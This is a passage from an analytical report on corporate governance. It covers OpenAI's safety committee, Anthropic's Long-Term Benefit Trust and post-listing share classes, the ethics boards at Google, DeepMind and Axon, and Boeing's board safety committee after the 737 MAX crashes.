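Begeek's *Paul Christiano rejoint OpenAI en pleine crise sur la sécurité* (2026) called the appointment a very political signal and not a reassuring one. The timing certainly helped OpenAI, which was under heavy criticism. The OpenAI Foundation could now present "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate" as one of its own directors. If the committee then approved a risky model in private, the public might trust the decision more because Christiano was a member, even if he had voted against it.

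A board seat can also limit what a critic says in public. Before September, Christiano could criticise OpenAI freely but knew less about it. He will now see a great deal of confidential information, but a director normally can't publish what he learns in meetings.

Christiano has ties to OpenAI. He worked there for four years, and in his statement he praised a recent post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Similar ties troubled the judge in the Oracle case. Christiano would also count as co-opted, but that measure is a poor guide here, as it was with Toner, because he said publicly on his first day that the company's current course was not safe enough.

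That statement limits how much credibility OpenAI can gain from him. It also gives him leverage, because he could damage OpenAI by resigning and saying that nothing had improved just as it was trying to sell shares to the public. That threat probably gives him more influence than his vote does, but he can carry it out only once, and the committee would then lose him. Toner and Tasha McCauley also spoke out after leaving the board, but Altman kept his job.

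On balance, Christiano's appointment makes the committee a better check, mainly because he can understand the evidence and has little reason to flatter the people who present it. The committee still may not use its powers, and his own standard of externally verifiable behaviour is the right one for judging whether it does. One way to apply that standard, which Toner suggested in her interview with WBOI, is to let independent auditors read a company's internal documents. OpenAI has agreed to this voluntarily, but she warned that such auditors are "a little bit at the mercy of the company" unless the law protects them. As a smaller step, OpenAI could publish with each major release whether the committee voted on it and what conditions it set. This need not reveal anything about how the model works.

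## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust: changing a board by a rule set in advance

Control of Anthropic's board passed to the Long-Term Benefit Trust on a schedule set by rules from 2023. The Trust gained the right to elect first one director, then two, and finally a majority. Anthropic wrote those rules on what Delaware's courts call a "clear day", before any dispute was in sight. It went public in November 2026 under a second set of rules, which gave its founders a majority of the votes on most other matters.

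### How the trust elects directors

In 2021, Anthropic wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for an early funding round. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so the company and its lawyers used the time to look for weaknesses in the plan and turned the committee into a trust. After a later funding round, Anthropic amended its charter to create a special class of shares, Class T, which only the trust can hold. These shares let the trustees elect and remove a set number of directors, but they pay nothing and carry no vote on ordinary stockholder business. Anthropic also gave its newer investors one board seat to fill.

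The trust's power grew in steps. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by outside lawyers who helped design the trust, describes a five-member board on which the trust would elect one director, then two, then three. Each step depended on time passing or on Anthropic raising enough money, but the trust was to elect a majority within four years regardless. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a LessWrong post, quotes a more exact timetable, with the second seat in July 2024 and the third that November.

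Anthropic said it went slowly because it wanted to be able to correct an experimental design, and because it thought a young company works best when few people have a say in its decisions.

The board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors "in consultation with Anthropic", as Anthropic put it in 2026. They must use their powers to make the company balance its stockholders' returns against its public mission. The company must also notify them of actions that could significantly alter it, though notice doesn't give them a veto. Anthropic wanted the trustees to concentrate on extreme events and did not expect them to intervene in day-to-day business.

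### When the trust's directors became a majority

| Date | Trustees | Directors |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Anthropic's board picks Jason Matheny, Kanika Bahl, Neil Buddy Shah (chair), Paul Christiano and Zach Robinson | The trust may elect one director of five |
| 2024 | | The trust may elect two directors from July and three from November; Jay Kreps, a software executive, joins |
| 2025 | Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, joins | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, joins |
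| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a law professor and former judge, joins; he later leaves to work for Anthropic | |
| Early 2026 | | Chris Liddell, a former White House official, joins |
| April 2026 | | Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of Novartis, joins |
| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke, former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joins | |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs, a physicist and former Harvard dean, joins | |

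When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority. Anthropic did not state in its notice on Liddell who elected him, but it was almost certainly the trust. With Narasimhan the board had seven members, so a majority was four. The trust had not appointed Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; or Yasmin Razavi of the investor Spark Capital, so its four directors must be Kreps, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan.

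The trust gained its majority in April 2026, well within the four-year limit, but the published timetable would have allowed it about 17 months earlier, in November 2024. The trustees may have preferred to take the time to find the right directors. The delay still favoured the executives, because an empty seat leaves the existing directors in charge, as OpenAI's deadlocked board found in 2023. By April 2026 the board had also grown from five seats to seven, but the trust had filled enough of them for a majority.

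By late October 2026, recent announcements had identified four of the trust's intended five trustees: Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* mentions the last three together.

### Who could override the trust before the listing

The 2023 design included what Anthropic called "failsafe" provisions, which let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rose as the trust gained seats. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which uses automated checks to compare claims with the company's charter, reports that stockholders at first needed either 75% of the voting power or majorities of the founders' and investors' stock. It puts the later threshold at 85% of the voting power, starting one year after the last step of the schedule,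 which would make it November 2025.

Raising the threshold from 75% to 85% made an override much harder, because opponents could then block one with just over 15% of the votes instead of just over 25%.

The LessWrong post argued that the trust might be powerless because investors could overrule it on terms the company had not published. Its author stopped worrying about the secret milestones once the timetable came out, but remained concerned about the investors' power. That concern was fair in 2024, because a trustee who expects stockholders to abolish the trust after an unpopular decision may never make one. Outsiders could not judge how likely stockholders were to abolish it without knowing how many votes were needed and who held them.

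Anthropic answered that hardly anyone gets such a structure right at the first attempt, so somebody had to be able to repair it. The company called the trust an experiment and wrote that it was "not yet ready to hold this out as an example to emulate". The argument has some force. The trustees choose their own successors and no one else can vote them out, so a trust that nobody could override would have the same defect as a self-perpetuating nonprofit board. Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that called Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's, even though Anthropic's gave a supermajority of investors a "kill switch".

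### What the share listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The offering closed the next day, after investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). In *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*, Mascarenhas and Lipschultz put the company's value at roughly $1.5 trillion.

Public investors can't use those shares to take over the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed with the US financial regulator before the sale, sets out five classes of stock:

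| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, one vote per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |
| T | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| F | A company formed by the seven co-founders | General matters, including the election of the other directors, with 50.1% of all votes |
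| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |

The founders' single Class F share always carries 50.1%, however many new shares Anthropic sells. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use it, and a majority normally decides. Dario Amodei therefore needs at least three co-founders to agree with him. Without a majority, the share generally follows the votes of the Class A holders. The company's reason for the arrangement, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, is that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

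The trust kept its right to elect a majority of the board, but who might override it has changed. Outside investors hold at most 49.9% of any vote in which Class F counts, so they can't assemble a supermajority without the founders. This largely answers the fear that big investors would abolish the trust to protect their returns. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, cited earlier as thezvi, concluded from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). If he is right, the people the trust is supposed to check can now override it.

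Unlike the trustees, the founders also have a great deal of money at stake. Their holdings, as listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, totaled about 1.7 billion Class A shares at the end of September 2026, worth about $141 billion at the offer price, or roughly 9% of the company. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which weakens the financial motive but does not remove it.

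If the trustees wanted to remove Dario Amodei, they couldn't dismiss him themselves, but the four directors they elect would normally have enough votes to do it. The trustees could replace any of the four who refused, and the founders' 50.1% would not count in electing the replacements. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders could then ask the employees to help them overrule the trust. At OpenAI in November 2023, the staff defeated the board by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff could make the same threat, and they might also be able to win a vote to overrule the trust.

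The directors elected by the trust already held a majority of the board when Anthropic filed these plans. Under Delaware law, a board normally has to propose changes to a company's charter, so these directors presumably accepted the founders' new powers. They may have thought that seven founders with a known commitment to safety were better than an unpredictable stock market. Even so, this was probably the most important decision about control of Anthropic since the trust gained its majority, and it gave the executives more power.

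If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day period begins, after which the company takes back the Class F share without paying for it. The trust would keep its seats, and ordinary stockholders would elect the remaining directors. Reuters, in an article carried by The Standard of Hong Kong, reported that the board would then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so stockholders could replace only about a third of it each year. The trust shares power with the founders until that point, but Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic afterward.

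### The safety policy of February 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how it will manage the risks of more capable models. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause development on its own if it lacked adequate safety measures, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement accusing the company of retreating from its promises. Oliver Hart, one of the economists behind the theory of amoral drift, was among the signers.

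The board very likely approved the revision, since a study of safety frameworks by Stelling and colleagues had found that changes to the policy needed its approval. The trust's directors held at most three of the six seats, so they were not yet a majority. If all three opposed the revision, they could block it with a tied vote, but they could not pass a policy without another director's vote.

The trustees had no vote on the change to the safety policy, but they could advise the board and management, a role Anthropic has said covers critical decisions about risk. They also had a right to notice of actions that could significantly alter the company or its business, though a change to a safety policy may not have qualified. Yet the subject was central to the trust's purpose. In 2023, Anthropic's example of the trust's work was making sure that the company's leaders carefully evaluate future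 models for catastrophic risks and do not put being first to market above everything else.

Since April 2026 the trust's directors have had the votes to restore the commitment, and in November critics were still complaining that it was gone. The directors may agree with the change. Mowshowitz interprets the share filing as meaning that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. A conscientious director could hold that view, because a company that stops alone may let a less careful competitor take the lead, but it also requires the least sacrifice from Anthropic. Without the directors' reasons, outsiders can't tell whether they weighed the loss of the commitment or just went along with management.

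### Applying the six questions

The trust's share of the board grew on a schedule rather than in response to a conflict, which is the clearest difference from OpenAI. The people who wrote the schedule were also giving up power, whereas most of the governments described earlier changed their courts to gain it. The founders' voting share deserves more suspicion because those who benefit from it include the two most senior executives, although Anthropic is not known to have created it after losing an argument with the trust.

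Trustees and directors are chosen less independently than the structure suggests. Anthropic's board picked the first trustees, who would go on to oversee it, and later trustees consult the company before choosing new ones. Daniela Amodei, an Anthropic executive, also helps choose directors as a member of the board's nominating committee. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to do that job, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls most of the board's seats.

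The co-option ratio, the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office, is of little use here because it doesn't reflect who chose them. Five of Anthropic's seven directors joined after Dario Amodei became chief executive, a ratio of 0.71, the same as OpenAI's board in March 2024. But Altman himself had suggested two of OpenAI's five, while trustees with no financial stake elected four of Anthropic's.

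The trustees' expertise is a better reason to doubt the trust. Mowshowitz calls it "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and the appointments support this view. Christiano was an alignment researcher, but the trustees who joined from 2025 onwards came from national security, law, economics and physics. None of the trust's four directors is known for work in AI safety either. Narasimhan does have relevant experience, since he has overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines in an industry where regulators can keep a product off the market. He and Liddell, another of the trust's directors, make up the board's safety and risk committee, which puts them in the best position to ask for evidence about a model.

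The trustees have less direct access to that evidence. They have a right to notice of some major actions and regular contact with management, but, like OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, they depend mostly on the company to tell them what is happening.

Executives can't dismiss a trustee, but one-year terms give trustees little security, because one who becomes a nuisance needs colleagues' votes every year to stay. Some trustees also have close relations with the company. Anthropic expects Bernanke to contribute to its economic research, and Cuéllar left the trust for a job at the company in the same year he became a trustee. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job influenced him, and Anthropic let the trust choose his successor. Still, scholars of court-packing count attractive job offers among the ways to empty a judge's seat, and the trust's independence would be more convincing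 if trustees had to wait a year or two before working for the company.

The trust's record is its weakest part, because neither the trust nor its directors have publicly refused Anthropic's executives anything. This could equally mean that the trust works so well that executives drop bad plans before presenting them, or that it would never object. Stelling and colleagues scored the trust highly for its design, not its conduct. OpenAI's committee looked just as passive until Zico Kolter testified that it had twice requested delays, and no lawsuit has yet required Anthropic's trustees to testify under oath.

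The listing should make a serious dispute on Anthropic's board harder to hide, because American public companies must tell investors when a director resigns over a disagreement with the company. But that rule does not cover trustees. If a trustee resigned in protest, or the others declined to renew a critic's term, the public might learn only that the trust had chosen someone new.

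## Advisory boards dissolved or replaced at Google, DeepMind and Axon

An advisory panel's votes do not bind the company, so the strongest response its members have when the company ignores them is to resign publicly. Nine of the twelve members of the AI ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, did this in June 2022. That same day, Axon paused the project they objected to, and it then set up a new council with a narrower job. Google had dissolved an outside AI council in 2019, nine days after announcing it. Its laboratory DeepMind had an ethics board whose members it refused to name.

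*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) identifies five choices a company makes when it creates such a board: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its membership, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and its resources. The paper lists options without testing them, so the experience of these three companies is useful evidence about which choices matter most.

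### Google's council of 2019

On 26 March 2019, Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, with eight outside members. According to Time, they were to advise on questions such as facial recognition and algorithmic bias. Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, presented the council as a complement to the internal processes Google used to apply its AI Principles. Piper (2019), in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*, reported that the council was due to meet four times that year.

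The protest was about who sat on Google's AI ethics council. Becker's Hospital Review's *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board* reports that Alessandro Acquisti, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, resigned on 30 March. Two days later, thousands of Google employees circulated a petition to remove Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her comments about transgender people and immigration. A drone company's place on the council was also controversial, according to FashionNetwork's *Google to pull plug on AI ethics council*. Google ended the council on 4 April, saying it could not work as intended "in the current environment".

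Google promised to "find different ways of getting outside opinions" but named no replacement, leaving only the internal processes that the council had been meant to complement.

Google dissolved the council under pressure from its own staff, before the council had done enough work to give unwelcome advice. Schuett and colleagues blame the choice of initial members and suggest leaving such choices to a formation committee with enough time and expertise. A committee might have foreseen the objections to James, but it would still have had to decide whether to include someone with her views. Google could also have replaced two members and kept the other six. By dissolving the whole council, Google avoided taking sides over James but lost the outside scrutiny it had just said it wanted.

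### DeepMind's ethics board and health panel

DeepMind's ethics board dates from Google's purchase of the company in January 2014. According to The Guardian, the public learned of it only through a leak to a news site. Senior people at DeepMind later confirmed that the board existed and cited it as evidence that the company took ethics seriously. But they would not say who was on it, what it discussed or whether it had formally met.

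This secrecy took away the board's main means of pressure. Because outsiders could not see the board, the company could have replaced a member who quit in protest without the public noticing. The board may have been active in private, but there is no public evidence either way.

DeepMind created a health panel in 2016 to review its work with Britain's National Health Service. In April 2019, the month Google ended its own council, Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* cited a Wall Street Journal report that Google was disbanding this panel too.

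DeepMind's managers had meanwhile spent years negotiating with Google for more independence. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). Google's parent company, Alphabet, called off the talks in late April 2021. An ethics board staffed mostly by senior Google executives would instead review DeepMind's research and its uses, according to a Wall Street Journal passage quoted in *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (Slashdot, 2021).

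Unlike a panel of professors, a board of senior executives can stop a project, but its members are also responsible for Google's commercial results. Google's executives became DeepMind's reviewers even though DeepMind's managers had asked for more independence from Google.

By 2023 DeepMind also had an internal Institutional Review Committee. According to Schuett and colleagues, who rely on DeepMind's own account, it oversaw the company's human rights policy and had played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. An internal committee can get information easily and knows how the company works. However, management can disband it at will, and its members have less protection if they argue for something unpopular.

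### Axon's first ethics board

Axon set up its AI ethics board in 2018 to advise on new policing technology, "not to formally approve particular products", according to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). Axon chose the first members. It had invited several civil liberties and racial justice advocates, but most declined, and an open letter criticised the board's composition and working principles. Existing members then suggested and approved later ones.

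Members received $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each of two full meetings, an amount that people with other careers could afford to lose. They signed non-disclosure agreements covering products in development, but could speak freely about a product once Axon had made it public. In the board's operating principles, Axon made commitments meant to guarantee the board's independence and access to information, including a requirement to involve it at the earliest stages of a new product.

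Axon's AI ethics board had no vote, but for a while it influenced the company's products because executives were willing to listen. In 2019 the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough for body cameras, and Axon agreed not to proceed, according to the Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board*. Members also credited themselves with persuading Axon to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media.

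### The vote on armed drones

In 2021 Axon told the board that it planned to develop a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed et al., 2023) describes the board's review, which took more than a year. A Taser works only up to 25 feet, so officers facing an armed person often use a gun. The board considered only this situation, where a drone seemed most likely to save lives.

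The board first designed a pilot with the strictest safeguards it could think of. A supervisor would have to confirm each shot, officers would have to be at the scene, and a police force would need permission from legislators. In May 2022 the board voted eight to four to advise against the pilot, even if Axon adopted every safeguard. Members worried that officers would misuse the weapon, use force more often, and come to see the people on their screens as less than human. All twelve found the decision difficult, because US police had shot and killed more than a thousand people in the previous year.

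Less than three weeks later, Axon went ahead with a different plan. A gunman had just killed nineteen children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. According to Protocol's *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us* (2022), an Axon employee emailed the board's chair, the law professor Barry Friedman, and gave the board about 48 hours to respond. Friedman called an emergency meeting and repeatedly asked the company to stop.

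On 2 June Axon (2022) announced that it had begun developing Taser drones for schools and other public places. It said the drones, linked to camera networks, could disable a gunman within 60 seconds, and it expected a full version in 2024. Axon's advisory board had never considered drones in schools, and most of its members had voted against an earlier proposal. Axon disclosed that vote near the end of the press release and said it had asked the board to "re-engage".

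Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, defended the board's lack of power in an online discussion that Protocol reported. He said the board's purpose was to bring in people sceptical of the police, and that letting it make binding decisions would defeat this purpose because Axon would have to add more members sympathetic to policing. This is a reasonable argument against giving the board a veto, but it doesn't justify the 48-hour notice, since Smith could still have rejected the board's advice after a proper consultation.

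Nine members resigned on 6 June. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had always understood their role to be advisory and that Axon had rejected their advice before. They objected that the company had bypassed its commitment to consult them and now proposed the kind of constant surveillance they had warned against for years. Only eight members had voted against the drone pilot, so at least one of the nine must have supported it, and the resignations were about more than disagreement over the pilot.

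### What the resignations achieved

Balsamo's *Company halts plans for Taser drone* (2022) reported that Axon halted the project the same day. The board's formal vote had not delayed the project's announcement. The resignations put pressure on Axon, but it had also faced public criticism since 2 June. In a statement printed in Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022), Smith attributed the pause to what Axon had learned from the public discussion and acknowledged that it had moved quickly.

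Schuett and colleagues list several ways to put pressure on a company that has no legal duty to follow a board's advice. The board can publish its advice, members can threaten to resign, employees can threaten to leave, and shareholders can campaign. At Axon, board members' public statements and resignations reinforced each other. A shareholder, the Jubitz Family Foundation, later put forward a proposal to end the drone programme.

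The former members also published their reasoning in January 2023. Their non-disclosure agreements allowed this because Axon had already announced the product. If the company had continued in secret, they could have resigned but might not have been able to explain why.

The members who resigned from Axon's board lost their influence over its later products. They also lost a view of police suppliers' plans that their statement had called "unparalleled". The board disbanded soon afterwards. Because the critics had left voluntarily, Axon was free to choose all their successors.

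Axon did not abandon the idea after the pause. In April 2023 it said it still saw opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" weapons, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). Axon told The Markup that it was exploring the concept but had no product for sale.

### The council Axon chose

In September 2022 Axon created the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which soon had eleven American and seven British members. The differences below come from the old board's first report, The Markup, and Axon's later web page *Our commitment to responsible innovation*.

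| | AI ethics board, 2018–2022 | Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, from 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Experts in AI, privacy, law enforcement, civil liberties and public policy | Community leaders, restorative justice advocates and academics |
| Leader | An outside chair | An Axon executive vice president |
| Scope | AI products from their earliest stages, and the board's own proposals | A limited number of early-stage products each year |
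| Operating principles | Public | Not on Axon's website in September 2023 |
| Reports | Public reports by the board, which Axon had removed from its website by September 2023 | None public in September 2023; Axon later offered a year-end report for 2023 |

Axon's new board members include a civil rights lawyer, prison reformers who have been in prison themselves and a woman whose son was killed by gun violence. They do not appear to have been chosen for their sympathy with the police. The first board had admitted that it was not diverse enough, and their experience fills that gap. But few of them have a technical background in AI, which may make it harder for them to challenge Axon's claims about how well a product works.

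The changes to the council's job are more worrying. Its leader works for Smith, and it sees only some products. In 2023 Axon declined to let The Markup interview members or say directly whether the council was advising on armed drones.

On 2 December 2025, Axon announced a test of face recognition on police body cameras in Edmonton, Canada, using watch lists of about 7,000 people. Smith (2025) wrote in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* that the technology had become much more accurate and that Axon was proceeding "with insights from" its advisory council. He did not say what the council had advised, so Axon could take credit for consulting it while the public couldn't tell whether its members had supported the test.

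In 2019, the old board had set conditions for any jurisdiction adopting the technology, which were far greater accuracy, equal performance across races and an open democratic process. Axon acknowledged in a statement to the Associated Press that distance, lighting and camera angle can reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's privacy assessment on the day of the announcement. Friedman told the AP that Axon should publish its evaluations and that neither police forces nor suppliers should make such decisions alone.

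Axon can fairly argue that a decision from 2019 should not bind it forever. The test was also cautious, since the roughly 50 officers did not see the matches and staff analysed the results later. But someone independent should judge whether the technology has improved enough, and the people who set the original conditions no longer had any role.

### Which design choices would have helped

Schuett and colleagues recommend letting a board appoint its own later members, so that the company can't gradually change the board's direction. Axon's first board largely did this, but it made no difference because Axon created another body. The paper also advises against removing members over the substance of their decisions, but a company can get around that rule too by dissolving the whole board.

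An ethics board's power depends on its legal structure. The only ethics board with binding powers that Schuett and colleagues found was Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. The board is separate from Meta, which funds it several years in advance through a trust. A contract could similarly give an AI ethics board a veto over products, but Schuett and colleagues expect most companies to refuse to give up so much control.

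A company could accept a weaker contract. It could promise to give the board a month's notice before announcing a product the board had opposed, to publish the board's advice the same day, and to give departing members a say in choosing their successors. Axon could still have announced its drones under those terms, but the board would have had time to consider their use in schools, and critics on the board could have resigned without leaving Axon to fill every seat.

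## Boeing and the evidence on boards rebuilt after a crisis

Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety when two of the company's 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The directors created one in August 2019. Less than five years later, a panel blew off another 737 MAX in flight, and outside experts reported that many employees did not understand the company's safety programme. Boeing is a single case, but researchers have also compared hundreds of companies that replaced directors after accounting scandals.

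### The duty to monitor

Shareholders can sue directors for failing to oversee a company as well as for disloyal decisions. The principle comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over allegations that it rewarded doctors for referring patients. Delaware's Court of Chancery wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them information about legal compliance.

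In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Delaware's Supreme Court held that directors breach this duty if they fail to set up any reporting system or controls, or if they set up a system and then knowingly ignore its warnings. Either breach requires bad faith, so carelessness is not enough. The judge in *Caremark* thought this might be the hardest claim in corporate law for a plaintiff to win, and for two decades courts dismissed most such claims early.

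*Marchand v. Barnhill*, decided in June 2019, gave these claims a more realistic chance of success. In 2015, ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries caused a listeria outbreak. Three people died, and the company recalled all its products and nearly went bankrupt, according to Dechert's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Caremark Claim* (2019). The directors argued that managers ran a food safety programme and that the company was subject to government inspections. But the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule requiring managers to report on it.

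The Supreme Court unanimously let the case proceed. Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Finds Directors May have Breached Caremark Duties* (2019) summarises the central point, that a board which leaves compliance entirely to management may have failed in its duty. Leo Strine, who had also decided the Oracle case on special committees, wrote the opinion. He again looked closely at personal ties, and doubted that a retired executive could impartially judge the family he owed his career to.

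### The ruling on Boeing's directors

Boeing's shareholders brought a similar claim, and in September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Court of Chancery refused to dismiss it. She accepted that aircraft safety was as central to Boeing as food safety was to Blue Bell. The shareholders alleged that the board had no committee for safety, did not discuss it regularly and had no procedure for hearing about it from management. They also alleged that the directors had treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. Zurn concluded that a majority of the directors faced "a substantial likelihood of liability", as JD Supra reported.

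Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Boeing*, describe the ruling as one of several in which independent directors faced possible personal liability after a product safety disaster. At that stage, Zurn had to assume that the plaintiffs' specific allegations were true, and did not find that Boeing's directors had broken the law. The directors then settled for $237.5 million, so the claims never went to trial. Their insurers paid the money, which went to Boeing because the shareholders had sued on the company's behalf.

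The shareholders had built their case from board papers, which Delaware lets stockholders request if they have a proper purpose. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) therefore advised boards to document their safety oversight in a form they could show to stockholders. This is sensible advice for a conscientious board, but a weak one can follow it too. If a committee meets every quarter and keeps minutes, it is hard to argue that the directors had no system at all, even if they never asked a difficult question. Boeing's board created its safety committee about two months after *Marchand*, so legal protection may have been one of its reasons.

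### The safety committee of 2019

Before creating the permanent committee, the board had a temporary one spend five months reviewing how Boeing designed and developed aircraft. According to Boeing (2019), Dennis Muilenburg, then chairman and chief executive, initiated the review. Edmund Giambastiani, a retired admiral and a director since before the crashes, led it. The review covered the company's policies and processes, not the directors' own failure to monitor safety.

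Giambastiani then became the first chair of the permanent Aerospace Safety Committee. Boeing (2019) also named Lynn Good, who ran an electricity company, and Lawrence Kellner, a former airline chief executive. All three had useful experience, since Giambastiani had served on nuclear submarines and Good and Kellner had run companies where accidents can kill people. But they were also sitting directors and defendants in the shareholders' lawsuit, so they would have been poor judges of whether the old board had ignored warnings about the MAX.

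The board added outsiders gradually. John Richardson, who had just retired as head of the US Navy, joined the board and the committee in October 2019, according to Boeing (2019). In 2021, Giambastiani retired from the board and David Joyce, a former head of General Electric's aircraft engine business, joined it.

In October 2019 the board also replaced Muilenburg as chairman with David Calhoun, a director since 2009. In Boeing's announcement, Calhoun said the board had "full confidence in Dennis as CEO". In December the board removed Muilenburg as chief executive, and Calhoun succeeded him. Boeing had changed its chief executive and added a safety committee, but people who had been on the board before the crashes held most of the important positions.

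The committee's best feature was its direct access to information. Boeing created a Product and Services Safety organisation whose head reported both to the chief engineer and to the directors on the committee. OpenAI's framework gives its safety committee no such reporting line from the company's internal safety advisers.

The committee's powers were modest. When Boeing created the committee, it said the committee's job was to "oversee and ensure" safe design, production and operation. Boeing's *Aerospace Safety Committee Charter* (2024) describes the committee's purpose only as assisting the board in this oversight. Members must be independent directors, but they need relevant expertise only "to the extent possible". Boeing's 2019 announcements did not give the committee the power to halt production or hold back an aircraft, although the full board could order either.

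### The door plug and the expert panel

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Federal investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug for a repair and had not put back the four bolts that held it. The investigators blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers.

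Unlike the two crashes, which had exposed problems in the aircraft's design, this was a manufacturing failure. It still fell within the safety committee's responsibilities, which had included manufacturing from the start.

A group of experts was already studying Boeing's safety practices, as AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in ‘Boeing’s Safety Journey’* (2024) noted. Congress had required the study in a 2020 law, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, chose the experts. From March 2023 to February 2024, they read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents, analysed seven surveys and held over 250 interviews. They published 27 findings and 53 recommendations in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, but did not investigate the door plug.

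Many of the findings concern changes Boeing made after the crashes:

| Change | What the panel found |
|---|---|
| "Speak Up", a confidential reporting portal (2019) | Employees doubted its anonymity and preferred to tell their managers, whose reports did not always enter the safety system |
| Safety considered in executives' pay (from 2019) | Product safety made up about 4% of the annual bonus for 2022 |
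| A company-wide safety management system, accepted by the FAA for commercial aircraft (2020) | The procedures followed international standards, but many employees did not know what the system was for |
| More independence for employees who approve designs on the FAA's behalf (2021) | Retaliation became harder but remained possible, and some employees still answered to their old supervisors |

The last row matters most for a company that polices itself. The FAA lets more than 1,000 Boeing employees inspect aircraft, approve designs and witness tests on its behalf. Boeing pays them, but the law requires them to act independently of the company while they do this work. Boeing moved them away from the design engineers and business units so that they wouldn't report to anyone with a deadline to meet. The FAA panel found that managers could still punish them through pay and the rankings used to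 decide furloughs. For some engineers, reporting lines had changed only "on paper", because they had little or no contact with their new supervisors.

The bonus figure also needs some explanation. Boeing's annual award for 2022 came to 116% of its target, and product safety contributed 5 of those percentage points:

5 ÷ 116 = 0.043, or about 4%

The safety committee advised on these measures, so it had some influence over executives' pay, but executives would have lost little by missing their safety goals. Their long-term incentive programme also required them to complete safety training. The panel noted that the formula might have changed for 2023.

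The panel also reported a "disconnect" between senior managers and the rest of the company on safety culture. Boeing could not give the panel figures showing whether its measures to protect the independence of staff working for the FAA were effective. In some cases, a manager who decided an employee's pay and promotion might also investigate that employee's safety report. An employee in that position might reasonably keep quiet, and the directors would then not hear of the problem.

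Senator Cantwell's office (2024) said the head of the FAA had given Boeing 90 days to produce a plan, although the review panel had suggested six months. In September 2024 the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

### What the committee changed

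Before the crashes, Boeing's directors had no regular way to hear about aircraft safety. The safety committee gave them one, which fixed the fault shareholders had complained about. The committee's members also became better qualified, and the board could no longer claim that safety was management's responsibility.

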